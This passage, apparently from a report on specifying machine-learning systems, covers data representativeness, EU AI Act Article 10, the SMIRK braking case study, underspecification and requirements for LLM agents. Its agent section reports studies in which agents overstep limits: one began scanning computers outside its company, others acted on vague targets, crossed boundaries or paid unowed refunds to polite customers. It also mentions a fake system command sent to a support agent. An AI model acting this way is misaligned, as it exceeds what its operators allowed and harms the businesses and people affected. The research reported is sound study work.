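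A data set with 700 people from each group would not match the population, because the two largest groups would make up a third of it instead of 85%. A random sample that matched the population would need about 18,700 people to include 700 from each group, even if the four smaller groups were equally large. A set of 36 carefully chosen people could cover every combination but would not support any conclusion about error rates. Chouldechova left the four smaller groups out of the analysis, so it contains no evidence on whether COMPAS treats them fairly.

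### The data rules of the EU AI Act

Legislators use these words too. Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets rules for the data behind high-risk systems, which include software that sorts CVs or scores applicants for credit. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. Developers use validation data to compare versions during development. The accompanying explanation, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67*, extends these requirements to labels.

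The article gives no numbers, but it hints at all three meanings of "representative". The data must have "appropriate statistical properties", including, where applicable, for the groups on whom the system will be used. They must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting. Data from Broward County might therefore be unsuitable for a court elsewhere, however many defendants they include. The article allows developers to meet these demands with a combination of data sets. Using one set that matches the population and another with enough people from each group avoids much of the conflict.

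"Sufficiently" refers to the system's intended purpose, so a developer has to specify the purpose before anyone can judge the data. The Commission's summary of the article leaves out "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible" and calls for data that are "representative, and free of errors". The summary is not legally binding, and a team that copied it into a specification would commit itself to a requirement that hardly any real data set can meet.

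Some of the article's other requirements are easier to check. Developers must address where the data come from and, for personal data, why they were originally collected. They must also state their assumptions about what the data measure. Under such a rule, the developer of the hospital's risk score would have had to write down that it used cost as a measure of medical need. A tester can check that this statement exists, and a clinician can object to it. The article also requires developers to look for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, and to identify gaps in the data.

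The Act largely leaves cars to separate vehicle legislation, which is to adopt corresponding requirements later. A car's pedestrian detector therefore does not have to comply with Article 10 directly.

### Standards and the timetable

European standards are supposed to turn the article's general terms into procedures. If a system conforms to a harmonised standard, meaning one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. Napolitano describes the draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, as requiring a developer to identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, choose and justify a measure for each risk, and set the tolerances before testing. The results go into a "bias profile" in the technical documentation. The draft also acknowledges that no system can optimise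 every fairness measure at once.

This specifies most of what "the system shall be fair" leaves open. Fixing the tolerance in advance is particularly valuable because a developer who sees the results first can choose a limit that the system already meets. The developer also has to show that the system is acceptable, so a test with too few people counts against the developer.

But the developer still chooses the measure and the limit. According to DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), the German listing for the draft, the standard covers bias that the developer and the user do not want "according to their specification". If a specification doesn't mention older applicants, the standard's starting list may prompt someone to add them, but the developer still decides what difference is acceptable. Napolitano notes that most developers of high-risk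 systems for employment, credit, education and welfare can assess their own systems, and that the people affected have no right to see the bias profile. Tests of the data and the output are mandatory, but tests of real-world outcomes are only recommended. A CV tool could therefore pass the mandatory tests even if recruiters ignored most of its recommendations for one group.

Technical report TR 24027, from the international bodies ISO and IEC, describes ways to measure bias, according to Singapore Standards' *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's technical specification *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) is the European adoption of an ISO/IEC document on reducing bias. *Standardised bias?* points out that a technical specification is not a standard. It can help a team choose a method, but following it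 does not give a developer the legal presumption of compliance. CEN-CENELEC is also working on a standard for the quality and governance of data sets.

The European bodies writing the standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard for the Act was ready, on quality management. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft of this standard had failed to win enough approval earlier in the year. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026.

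| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amended Act, including the wider permission to process sensitive data for bias checks |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 10 for uses such as hiring, credit and education |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 10 for AI in regulated products that the Act covers directly |
| 2 August 2030 | The deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

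Other systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A company could therefore sell a CV tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same design without meeting Article 10. Retraining a learned component on new data could end the exemption if it counts as a significant design change.

### Explainable to whom, about what and for which purpose

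Fairness and explainability are connected, because a rejected applicant who cannot find out why has little chance of showing that the decision was unfair. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives this as one reason for regulating AI. Yet "the system shall be explainable" is no easier to test than "the system shall be fair". *A Catalogue of Concerns for Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Villamizar, Kalinowski and Lopes, 2022) includes explainability among 45 concerns, but describes it only as the need to understand the reasons for a model's inferences.

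According to Köhl and colleagues' 2019 analysis of explainability, an explanation has to make a particular group of people understand a particular aspect of the system in a particular context. A requirement must therefore state who needs the explanation, what it should explain and what they need it for. A rejected applicant may want to know what to change before applying again, while an inspector may want to know whether the model relies on religion. Vogelsang and Borg interviewed a car specialist who distinguished explaining a whole model from explaining a single prediction. The inspector may need an explanation of the whole model, which would be of little use to the applicant.

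Once these points are settled, a team can write a requirement such as this one:

- After reading the explanation of their own result, at least 80% of rejected applicants in a trial shall correctly identify which of four changes to their application would have led to a recommendation.

A tester can check the answers by making each change and running the model again. If the tester only asked applicants whether the explanation was clear, a clear explanation that misdescribes the model could pass. The 80% figure is only an example, and an inspector would need a different test.

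Explainability can also conflict with accuracy. The finance specialist whom Vogelsang and Borg interviewed often restricts models so that people can see how inputs relate to outputs. His customers usually prefer these models, even though they predict less well. The loss is not inevitable, since the newer pneumonia model was readable and more accurate than logistic regression. A customer can therefore ask for the best readable model and the best unrestricted one, compare their error rates, and decide how much accuracy to give up for explainability.

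## From a system's goal to requirements on its component and data

If a carmaker wants its cars not to hit pedestrians, engineers have to turn that goal into requirements on the learned component, such as a maximum miss rate, and on its data, such as what the training images must show. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives a complete example. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. Its code, data and safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use) are open to anyone.

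SMIRK has a radar and a camera. When the radar finds an object that the car is about to hit, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects objects unlike those in the training data. If the object passes this check and a few simple rules, such as that a pedestrian cannot be flying, the car brakes with full force.

Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. In its six stages, engineers define the component's role in the system's safety, write requirements for it, collect data, train the model, test it on data not used in training, and test it inside the whole system. Each stage ends with an argument that its results support the safety requirements. The stages produce 34 documents, data sets and other pieces of evidence. AMLAS specifies what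 engineers have to justify, but they must set the numbers themselves.

### From emergency braking to a 7% miss rate

SMIRK's top requirement is to start emergency braking if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Participants in a hazard workshop identified two ways SMIRK could violate it. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the person may die, but the driver can still brake. If SMIRK brakes for something else, that can also be fatal, and the driver can do nothing about it. The team therefore required the component to recognise pedestrians whenever the radar indicates a collision less than four seconds away, and to reject false alarms that do not resemble the training data.

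The four seconds come from an earlier braking system whose design SMIRK follows. Borg and colleagues also checked the figure against braking distances at various speeds. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, the car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which is close to the 80 metres in most of the numerical targets. But if a pedestrian is running towards the car at 15 km/h, the upper limit for pedestrians, the radar triggers at 94 metres, and none of the targets applies for the first 0.6 seconds.

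The team adapted several targets from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* by Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), a study of a self-driving car.

| Target for the pedestrian detector | Where the number came from |
|---|---|
| 93% accuracy within 80 m | An example in the AMLAS guidance, then trials with SMIRK |
| At most 7% of pedestrians missed within 50 m | Earlier work by a member of the team |
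| At most one false alarm per 1,000 images within 80 m | Earlier work by a member of the team |
| In 99% of five-image sequences, nobody within 80 m missed in more than one image | Gauerhof and colleagues |
| Position correct to within 50 cm | Gauerhof and colleagues |
| At least 10 images per second | A faster rate would hardly shorten the braking distance |

Only the justification for the last number refers to braking. The trials showed that a detector can reach 93%, but not whether 93% is safe enough, and nobody calculated how many collisions a 7% miss rate would cause.

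The 20 data requirements come under four headings: relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Some are easy to check. For example, the images must show pedestrians at distances from 10 to 100 metres, and a labelled box may be at most 10% larger than needed to enclose the person. Others require judgement, such as ensuring fairness with respect to gender. The team compared its data with Swedish statistics, in which men make up 39% of the population but 57% of the pedestrians killed, and settled on 50% men, 37.5% women and 12.5% children. Using each of the eight human figures they took from the simulator equally often gives the same shares.

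The exercise was possible because the operating context was narrow. SMIRK drives on single-lane country roads with clear markings, between green fields, on clear days with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at constant speed. The requirements cover only upright people, which avoids most of the trouble with defining "pedestrian". The team could therefore list every combination it wanted and generate 616 scenes for each figure. Even so, it seems to have missed pedestrians who stand still. The data must include them, but the speeds in the scripts range from 1 to 4 metres per second.

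### What the average concealed

Engineers who had not helped develop the model tested it on images of a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. None of the three appeared in the development data.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
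| False alarms per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The testers concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements, but the complete system passed the last row only because the test applied a looser limit than the specification. The detector alone meets the specified limit in that row but raises too many false alarms, so neither version meets the whole specification.

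Two of the measures are also defined in unexpected ways. The testers calculated "accuracy" by dividing correct detections by all images, so an image without a pedestrian could never count as correct. Such images made up 3.7% of the total within 80 metres, and a perfect detector would have failed if they had made up more than 7%. False alarms include real pedestrians whose boxes are badly placed. About half of the detector's false alarms were children, for whom braking would have been right.

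The most serious problem is that the anomaly detector wrongly rejected some figures far more often than others. It rejected the businesswoman in 13 images, the child in 203 and the construction worker in 2,546, always at less than 50 metres. The published results do not break down the construction worker's images by distance, but if he appeared near the car about as often as the child did, SMIRK missed him there in more than 8% of the images. That is above the 7% limit, which applies only to the average. This is probably because the training data contained only three adults in ordinary clothes. The anomaly detector is supposed to reject what does not resemble the training data, but another requirement is to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance, and the two requirements can conflict when the pedestrian is a construction worker.

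Mistaken rejections matter more than ordinary misses because SMIRK permanently treats a rejected object as an anomaly, so a later, clearer image cannot correct the error.

In 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian, SMIRK braked every time and avoided 23 collisions. In the two collisions, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. SMIRK never braked for the cones, cubes and other shapes in 13 further drives, and repeating the drives with small random changes also went well. Only four of the 25 drives involved the construction worker, too few to rule out a rare failure.

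### The same numbers at a pedestrian crossing

Gauerhof and colleagues started from the goal that a car shall stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. Their detector must recognise people on or near the crossing from 50 metres away, which they give as the comfortable stopping distance from 60 km/h on a damp road. But they assume that braking slows the car by 20 km/h every second, and at that rate it stops in three seconds and 25 metres. The other 25 metres would allow a sensible 1.5 seconds to react, but they don't give that as the reason.

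They let the detector miss a person in one image out of five, because the software that receives its output ignores changes lasting a single image. Their camera takes 30 images a second, so five images last a sixth of a second. SMIRK uses the same allowance at 10 images a second, so five images last half a second, in which a car at 70 km/h travels nearly ten metres. The 50-centimetre limit on position is based on the researchers' judgement that it leaves enough safety margin.

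Borg and colleagues could generate data to fit their requirements, but Gauerhof and colleagues had to check existing data against theirs. JAAD, a public set of driving videos, failed to meet most of them. The car was meant for British roads, but the videos came from North America and Eastern Europe. They showed no fog, and nobody running, with a disability or with an umbrella. Most pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres. A detector trained on these videos had a miss rate of 29% for people more than 50 pixels tall and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels, averaged over several false-alarm levels.

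This failure is a good argument for writing data requirements down, because a team can use the list of gaps to decide what to record next. The list doesn't show how much to record. Gauerhof and colleagues require a "sufficient range" of weather, people and distances. Borg and colleagues replaced "sufficient" with words such as "complete" and "all". A tester can check whether the data meets that wording for a catalogue of eight figures, but not for the population of Britain.

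### Deriving an accuracy from a hazard

In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate the component's targets from the hazard. Their example is a system that keeps a car in the middle of its lane on a US highway. The probability that the car leaves the safe area must be below one in 100 million per hour. They conclude, partly from the dimensions of the lane and the car, that the estimate of the car's sideways position may be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for at most 143 images in a row.

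The hard step is getting from there to an accuracy for single images, because an error in one image makes an error in the next more likely. Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that the probability of an error grows by 5% with each image, and that the total for 143 images must stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. They arrive at a maximum error rate of 2.7%. Their figure can be reproduced by multiplying 143 probabilities:

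0.027 × (0.027 × 1.05) × (0.027 × 1.05²) × … × (0.027 × 1.05¹⁴²) ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

Nearly half of these factors are greater than 1, which is impossible for a probability. The table shows how much the answer depends on this one assumption.

| Assumption about errors in successive images | Highest error rate allowed | Lowest accuracy allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of each other | 86% | 14% |
| 5% more likely each time, up to 100% | 24% | 76% |
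| 5% more likely each time, without a cap | 2.7% | 97.3% |
| One error means that all the images are wrong | 0.00000006% | practically 100% |

Shahbeigi and colleagues settle on a required accuracy of 88.9%, which allows four times as many errors as their own calculation does. They justify this figure with other safeguards in the car and with test results, but do not show how these lead to 88.9%. They stress that engineers cannot deal with systematic failures by setting an error rate, and have to find and remove them during development.

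Another of their requirements limits the mean squared error of the detected lane positions to 0.66 metres. But squared error is measured in square metres, and a mean squared error of 0.66 square metres would allow a typical error of about 0.81 metres, which is more than the intended limit.

Showing the calculation is still an advance, because it lets anyone find these problems. An engineer who disagrees with the 5% growth can measure how errors really cluster and redo the calculation, whereas SMIRK's 93% has no calculation to check. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave deriving data requirements from these targets to future work.

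### Fixing the operating context

If nobody writes down the operating context, the training data determine it. Heyn describes a detector for electric arcs in switchboards. Arcs can injure people and damage equipment, so the detector has to trip a circuit breaker within milliseconds. It combines an infrared camera with temperature and magnetic-field sensors, and uses a model trained on typical arcs to recognise the pattern.

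The signal an arc produces in these sensors depends on the connected load and the electrical properties of the installation. If the training data come from a switchboard that feeds motors, the model learns to recognize arcs in that switchboard. It may miss arcs in a switchboard with other loads, or in the original one as components age. A requirement to "detect 99% of arcs within five milliseconds" doesn't specify the load, the installation or the age of the components. The detector could therefore pass its acceptance test in one building and fail in the next, and the supplier could still truthfully claim to have met the requirement.

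Heyn uses the no-free-lunch theorems to support the need for a defined context. According to these mathematical results about learning, all methods have the same expected error on cases outside the training data when averaged over every possible relationship between inputs and right answers, with each relationship weighted equally. This does not imply that every method does badly on new data.

Suppose a detector encounters four kinds of reading that were not in its training data. Each could mean "arc" or "no arc", so there are 16 possible sets of right answers. Whatever the detector answers, it gets two of the four right on average over those 16. The physics of real switchboards makes some of the 16 far more likely than others, so a detector may still work well in a new building. But this assumes that the new building resembles the old one in certain ways. A specification can state that assumption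 as a range of loads and component ages, so that an electrician can check whether a particular switchboard falls within it.

Writing such a range is harder for products that move around or change. A smart mirror with voice control might hang in a quiet bedroom or a railway station. Carmakers add functions to cars after selling them, and Heyn notes that the industry has no common definition of a vehicle's operating context. A car can also leave its context suddenly, through an accident or a fault, and must still be able to stop safely. Shahbeigi and colleagues suggest starting with a small part of the context, such as sunny weather, and attaching the requirements to that part. Engineers then add rain and other conditions one at a time until the parts cover everything that affects the model, though somebody still has to identify those conditions.

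### What engineers say about data and monitors

For *An Investigation of Challenges Encountered When Specifying Training Data and Runtime Monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten people about these problems for 60 to 90 minutes each. Eight came from five companies, in fields such as cars, telecommunications and industrial cameras, and two were academics who had worked in industry. The researchers sorted the answers into 17 challenges.

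Six interviewees said they lacked requirements on the variety of the data, or any criterion for when the data were complete. One had been told to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and asked, "What does that mean?" Another wanted to know how much of the data should come from darkness, rain and snow. Three blamed an unclear operating context. Five found little help in safety standards. ISO 26262, for instance, specifies acceptable hardware faults per hour but gives no failure rates for software.

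Nobody had a good measure of variety. Malleswaran and Dinakaran (2022), in *Challenges in Specifying Safety-Critical Systems with AI-Components*, the master's thesis for which the interviews took place, report that one interviewee suggested entropy and also called the problem extremely difficult. Entropy measures how evenly examples are spread over categories:

entropy = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

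where each *p* is a category's share of the data. With four categories, it ranges from 0, if all the examples are in one, to 2, if each has a quarter. The test set that Kuwajima and colleagues proposed, with 40% fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights, scores 1.85. So does a set with 40% rainy nights and 10% fine days, because entropy ignores which category has which share. It also misses any category that nobody listed, such as fog, and it treats a thousand near-copies of one image like a thousand different ones. A minimum entropy could catch a badly lopsided data set, but it can't replace a list of conditions with a number for each.

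Runtime monitors, such as SMIRK's anomaly detector, are programs that check a model while it is in use. Five interviewees found it hard to define what a monitor should measure and where to set the limit. Many models report a confidence with each answer, but it is often unclear how this relates to the chance that the answer is right. Suppliers may refuse to reveal how their models work, and a car's computer has little spare capacity to run a monitor.

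One interviewee added that a monitor makes the system detect fewer real cases. In SMIRK, for example, the anomaly detector cut false alarms within 80 metres from 330 to 23 but raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. Heyn and colleagues recommend dividing the safety requirements between the model and the monitor, so that the monitor does not have to meet them all. The combination also needs its own limits, because the model and the monitor can each meet their requirements while the two together still miss the construction worker.

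Ten people are too few to show how common these problems are, and the companies helped choose them. But the vague requirements these people quoted came from real projects, and a reader can see that nobody could check those requirements.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

Even with a fixed context and good data, a performance target can leave much of a model's behaviour unspecified. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. Developers often treat these models as interchangeable, although they may behave differently in use. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* distinguishes underspecification from two better-known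 faults, poorly chosen data and a training task that does not match the real one, such as predicting cost instead of medical need. Even after developers fix both, behaviour can vary from one training run to the next.

An accuracy target limits how many errors a model makes, but not which ones. A model meets a requirement of 98% accuracy on 1,000 test images if it makes 20 errors or fewer, and there are about 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 images out of 1,000. The requirement also doesn't limit errors on images outside the test set.

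Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted the same pre-trained speech recogniser six times with the same 460 hours of audiobook recordings. They changed only the random seed, a number that determines, among other things, the order of the training examples. The six versions' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on other audiobook recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of speech. A customer who chose the version with the best audiobook score would have picked the one that did worst on Common Voice.

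The seed also affected fairness. For Black speakers, whom the system served worst, the error rate varied by 4.68 points between the six versions. The usual margin of error, calculated from a single version, was only 1.76 points wide. A supplier could therefore meet a limit on differences between groups, then exceed it after retraining on the same data.

The seed mattered less with 960 hours of more varied data, including harder recordings, though it still had an effect. Going through the 460 hours three times instead of once did not help. A larger model from the same family showed a similar pattern over three runs, with gaps of 0.06 and 2.66 points. These results come from one family of models and a handful of runs, so the exact figures will not carry over to a pedestrian detector.

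Variation between training runs also makes suppliers harder to compare. In simulations, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), a paper on medical imaging, found that this variation increases the evidence needed to claim that one model is better than another. It matters less to a customer who buys one finished model, because if that model passes tests under the right conditions, other training runs don't matter until the first update.

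Someone also has to choose between versions of the detector with similar scores. By default, the software behind SMIRK's detector ranks them with a formula that gives most weight to how precisely the boxes are placed. Borg and colleagues replaced it with a simpler measure that was easier to understand. They considered adding fairness to the formula but decided against it, also to keep it easy to understand, so the choice did not account for differences between pedestrians.

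A specification can narrow the choice with stress tests, which examine behaviour that an average does not constrain. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a study of a prostate cancer model, lists three common kinds that D'Amour and colleagues described. Testers can compare subgroups, test on data from changed conditions, or alter one feature of an input and check whether the output changes as it should. For SMIRK, this could mean a separate miss rate for each human figure, a test on another simulator, and pairs of images in which only the pedestrian's clothes differ. The first would probably have exposed the problem with the construction worker. But each separate limit needs its own sample, and someone with domain knowledge has to decide which groups and conditions are worth the extra data.

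## Requirements for systems built on pre-trained language models

A shop that wants a program to answer its customers will usually start from a pre-trained language model, which a supplier has trained on data that the shop did not choose and cannot inspect. A team that trains its own pedestrian detector can at least choose the training images. The shop's developers describe the behaviour they want in a prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives with each customer's message. They try the prompt on a small set of test cases and adjust the wording until they are satisfied. Many of these systems are agents, meaning that the model can also use tools, for example to look up an order or pay out a refund.

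Missing training data matter less here because a prototype works from the first day, but developers still lack data to test it. If they try 20 conversations and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%.

The shop also inherits any bias in the supplier's data and cannot trace it to how the data were collected or labelled. A data requirement such as "the label shall measure health, not spending" does not help the shop, which never sees the labels. The shop can only put requirements on the output, for example that the agent shall make the same decision when two complaints differ only in the customer's name.

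A pre-trained language model already contains a lot of general domain knowledge. It can explain what a refund is and roughly what consumer law requires. But it can't apply a particular shop's rules, such as refunding the delivery charge when a parcel is more than three days late, unless somebody puts them in the prompt or in a document the model can search.

### What models do when a prompt leaves requirements out

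Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models meet unstated requirements when explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task they compiled 20 plausible requirements from published prompts, from a language model's suggestions about what might go wrong, and from mistakes in sample outputs. A travel adviser, for instance, should remind people about visas and warn them about the weather. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements, rotated so that every requirement was stated equally often. Scripts or another language model then checked the outputs against all 20.

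On average, leaving a requirement out lowered the share of outputs that met it by 22.6%. But in 41.1% of cases, the model still met the unstated requirement in at least 98% of its outputs. Models reached this threshold for 70.7% of the requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but for only 22.9% of those that apply under certain conditions, such as the weather warning.

The 41.1% figure depends heavily on the list of requirements, and a list with fewer formatting rules would probably have given a lower figure. The checking was also too imprecise for the threshold, which allows only 2% of outputs to fail, because the language models that checked the outputs disagreed with people in about 4.4% of cases.

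Whether a model met an unstated requirement also depended on the rest of the prompt. Results for the same requirement varied more than twice as much between prompts when the requirement was unstated as when it was stated. A developer who adds an instruction about tone may therefore change how often the model mentions visas, and would have no reason to check for that change.

The obvious remedy is to write every requirement into the prompt. When Yang and colleagues stated requirements one at a time, the models met them in 98.7% of outputs. With 19 in the same prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3, a smaller model. If the model meets each of the 19 independently 85% of the time, the share of outputs that meet all of them is

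0.85¹⁹ ≈ 5%

compared with 78% at the higher rate. Some requirements conflicted with each other, but others suffered without any obvious conflict. GPT-4o's score for using analogies and examples, for instance, fell by 81.3%.

Yang and colleagues suggest keeping a complete list of requirements but stating only some of them in the prompt. An automatic search chose which ones to state, leaving out many that the model met anyway. This raised the average score by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by 41% to 45%. They tested it mainly on Llama 3.3, which had the most trouble with long prompts. Developers still have to test the requirements they leave out, because meeting them now depends on the default behavior of one version of one model.

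### When the supplier updates the model

Those behaviors can change when the model is updated, even if the developers change nothing. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. Most results stayed the same or improved after an update, but 22.9% got worse. Of the unstated requirements, 5.9% got worse by more than 20%, almost twice the share for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, outputs became 48% less likely to be easy to skim.

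A few dozen test conversations will reveal a change that large, but smaller ones are easy to miss. Suppose the old version confirms the order number in 90% of conversations and the new one in 76%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, the shop needs about 110 conversations with each version.

A contract can require the supplier to announce updates and keep the old version available while the shop repeats its acceptance test. This gives the shop time to adjust the prompt, but suppliers eventually withdraw old versions. The shop therefore has to budget for repeated testing, including tests of requirements that aren't in the prompt.

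### Do newer models cope better?

The models in these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025. The experiments from 2026 test what agents do when an instruction is incomplete, which is more consequential, but they do not repeat the earlier measurements.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed part of the information from each of 48 computer tasks. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with four harnesses (the programs that connect a model to its tools). "Constraints" in the table are rules about what the agent may do, such as which data it may access.

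| What the agent received | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| No clear goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Missing context, such as which source to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| No stated constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The zero is partly due to the study's design. Huang and colleagues gave the agents tools that would break rules the agents had never seen, then judged them by those rules. A new employee would also break some of them but might ask, whereas with three of the four harnesses the agents asked for information or permission in only about one incomplete task in ten. The result for missing goals is too harsh, because nobody answered the agents' questions and a run that stopped to ask usually counted as unfinished.

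An agent that does not ask what an unclear instruction refers to can easily act on the wrong thing. For *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents maintenance jobs such as deleting old files. When the instruction named its target exactly, 67.9% of the agents' actions were correct and within bounds, but only 8.6% were when it used the vaguest references, such as "the old one". Agents acted almost as often on shared live systems, where mistakes spread, as on contained ones (64.0% compared with 65.5%). They crossed a boundary in 27% to 46% of all runs. The abstract gives 55.8% to 67.8%, which is the share of only those runs in which the agent acted. Most of the models were small, such as Claude Haiku 4.5.

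The test closest to the shop's situation is *Context2Agent Bench* by Devanathan, E and colleagues (2026). Coding agents, some running on recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5, read a company's documents and built a customer-support agent from them. The researchers tested the support agents on 668 requests from simulated customers. In one experiment, they deleted decisive clauses from the company's rules, so that the correct response was to leave a field alone or pass the case to a person. The share of requests handled correctly fell by a median of 15 percentage points. One deleted clause had named the team responsible for exporting audit logs. The support agents built by six of the seven coding agents failed every request about it. They sent the requests to a team that appeared only in a retired note and told customers that this team would handle them.

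Stating a rule was not always enough either. When simulated customers who were not entitled to a payout politely asked agents to skip the usual steps, about nine in ten paid, even when they had the rule. None paid when a customer's message contained a fake system command to issue $500. Devanathan and colleagues attribute the payouts to a bias towards being helpful. A shop could not trace that bias to any training step, but would notice that customers who argue get money they aren't owed.

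All the support agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than some of the builders used, and each combination was tested only once. A newer model might resist polite customers better. None of these experiments tests whether recent models still lose track of requirements when one prompt contains 19 of them, so the drop to 85.0% may be out of date. Recent models do still tend to fill a gap without mentioning it.

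### How teams work out requirements for agents

Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*, interviewed 36 practitioners for 60 to 90 minutes each about how they decide what an agent must do. Of these, 26 were software developers, and 22 worked in Europe. The researchers used grounded theory, a method in which they analyse interviews as they go, recruit further people to fill the gaps, and build an explanation from the results. They call theirs BARD, for Behavioral Agent Requirement Discovery. It describes a loop with four phases:

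- Scoping: the team starts from a vague need and decides which parts of it call for an agent and which conventional software can handle.
- Building: the team chooses the model and tools and writes the prompt, which one practitioner put at 80% of the work.
- Evaluating: the team runs the agent repeatedly on test cases, and the client decides whether the results are good enough.
- Discovering: failures reveal requirements that nobody had written down, and the team goes back to scoping.

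One participant's agent, which was supposed to analyse log files, took the role of "analyst" too literally and began writing scripts to scan computers outside the company. Nobody had thought to include a rule against this, although such a rule seems obvious afterwards.

Practitioners disagreed about prompt writing, which one called a requirements decision and another called a technical tweak. A developer who sees the prompt as code may change what the system must do without telling the client. In follow-up conversations, participants said that the prompt often replaces a separate requirements document. Cannavale and colleagues recommend keeping a record of its versions and reviewing it with the people who commissioned the agent.

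The loop is not new. As Breaux and Singhal recall, Winston Royce argued in 1970 that testing was when people first experienced requirements instead of analysing them. Cannavale and colleagues accept that iteration is familiar, but they see novelty in how the requirement changes from a description into a set of criteria for judging behaviour.

The evidence is self-reported, since the researchers did not look at any prompts or test sets. Six participants confirmed the theory, but the researchers had built it partly from those participants' accounts. They did not report how many projects went through the whole loop or compare the resulting agents. One participant with a small, well-defined project said the first simple specification had been about right. Teams should therefore still try to write requirements at the start. The researchers also expect the loop to fit less well in regulated fields.

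### Test cases as a stand-in for a specification

If requirements turn into criteria for judging behaviour, the test set can end up as the only specification. Developers and clients can easily discuss concrete cases, and everyone can see whether the agent passes. But the set covers only the cases somebody thought of, and people revise their criteria when they see output.

One of the BARD participants said that the team's test set often comes from a language model. Such tests may leave out whatever the builder overlooked. In *τ^τ-Bench*, an experiment by Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), coding agents had to build customer-service agents from a company's records and from a simulated client who knew things the records omitted. The best coding agent, using Claude Opus 5, produced agents that passed 23.9% of the test conversations, compared with 82.2% for a reference written by experts.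 The reasons included badly managed running costs, but the coding agents also hardly questioned the client and tested their work on cases that reflected their own incomplete understanding.

Running the same case several times does not reliably expose a gap in the requirements. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) examined programming tasks with incomplete descriptions. For 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and task set, ten attempts produced programs that all behaved the same way. A developer could easily mistake this consistency for a sign that the description was complete.

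A test also won't reveal a gap in the requirements if it measures a quality that the gap doesn't affect. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details such as the country or the period from research questions, then gave the questions to agents that search the web and write reports. The reports met fewer of the criteria for the full question, but their citations supported the claims about as well as before, so a test of citations alone would have missed the problem.

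Devanathan and colleagues designed many of their test cases in pairs, a method a shop could copy. In some pairs, two customers send the same opening message but their circumstances call for different answers, so an agent that always makes the same assumption must fail one of the cases. Other pairs fall on either side of a limit, such as flight delays of 179 and 180 minutes. Cases like these express a rule almost as clearly as a sentence would, but whoever writes them has to know the rule.

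### The specification paradox

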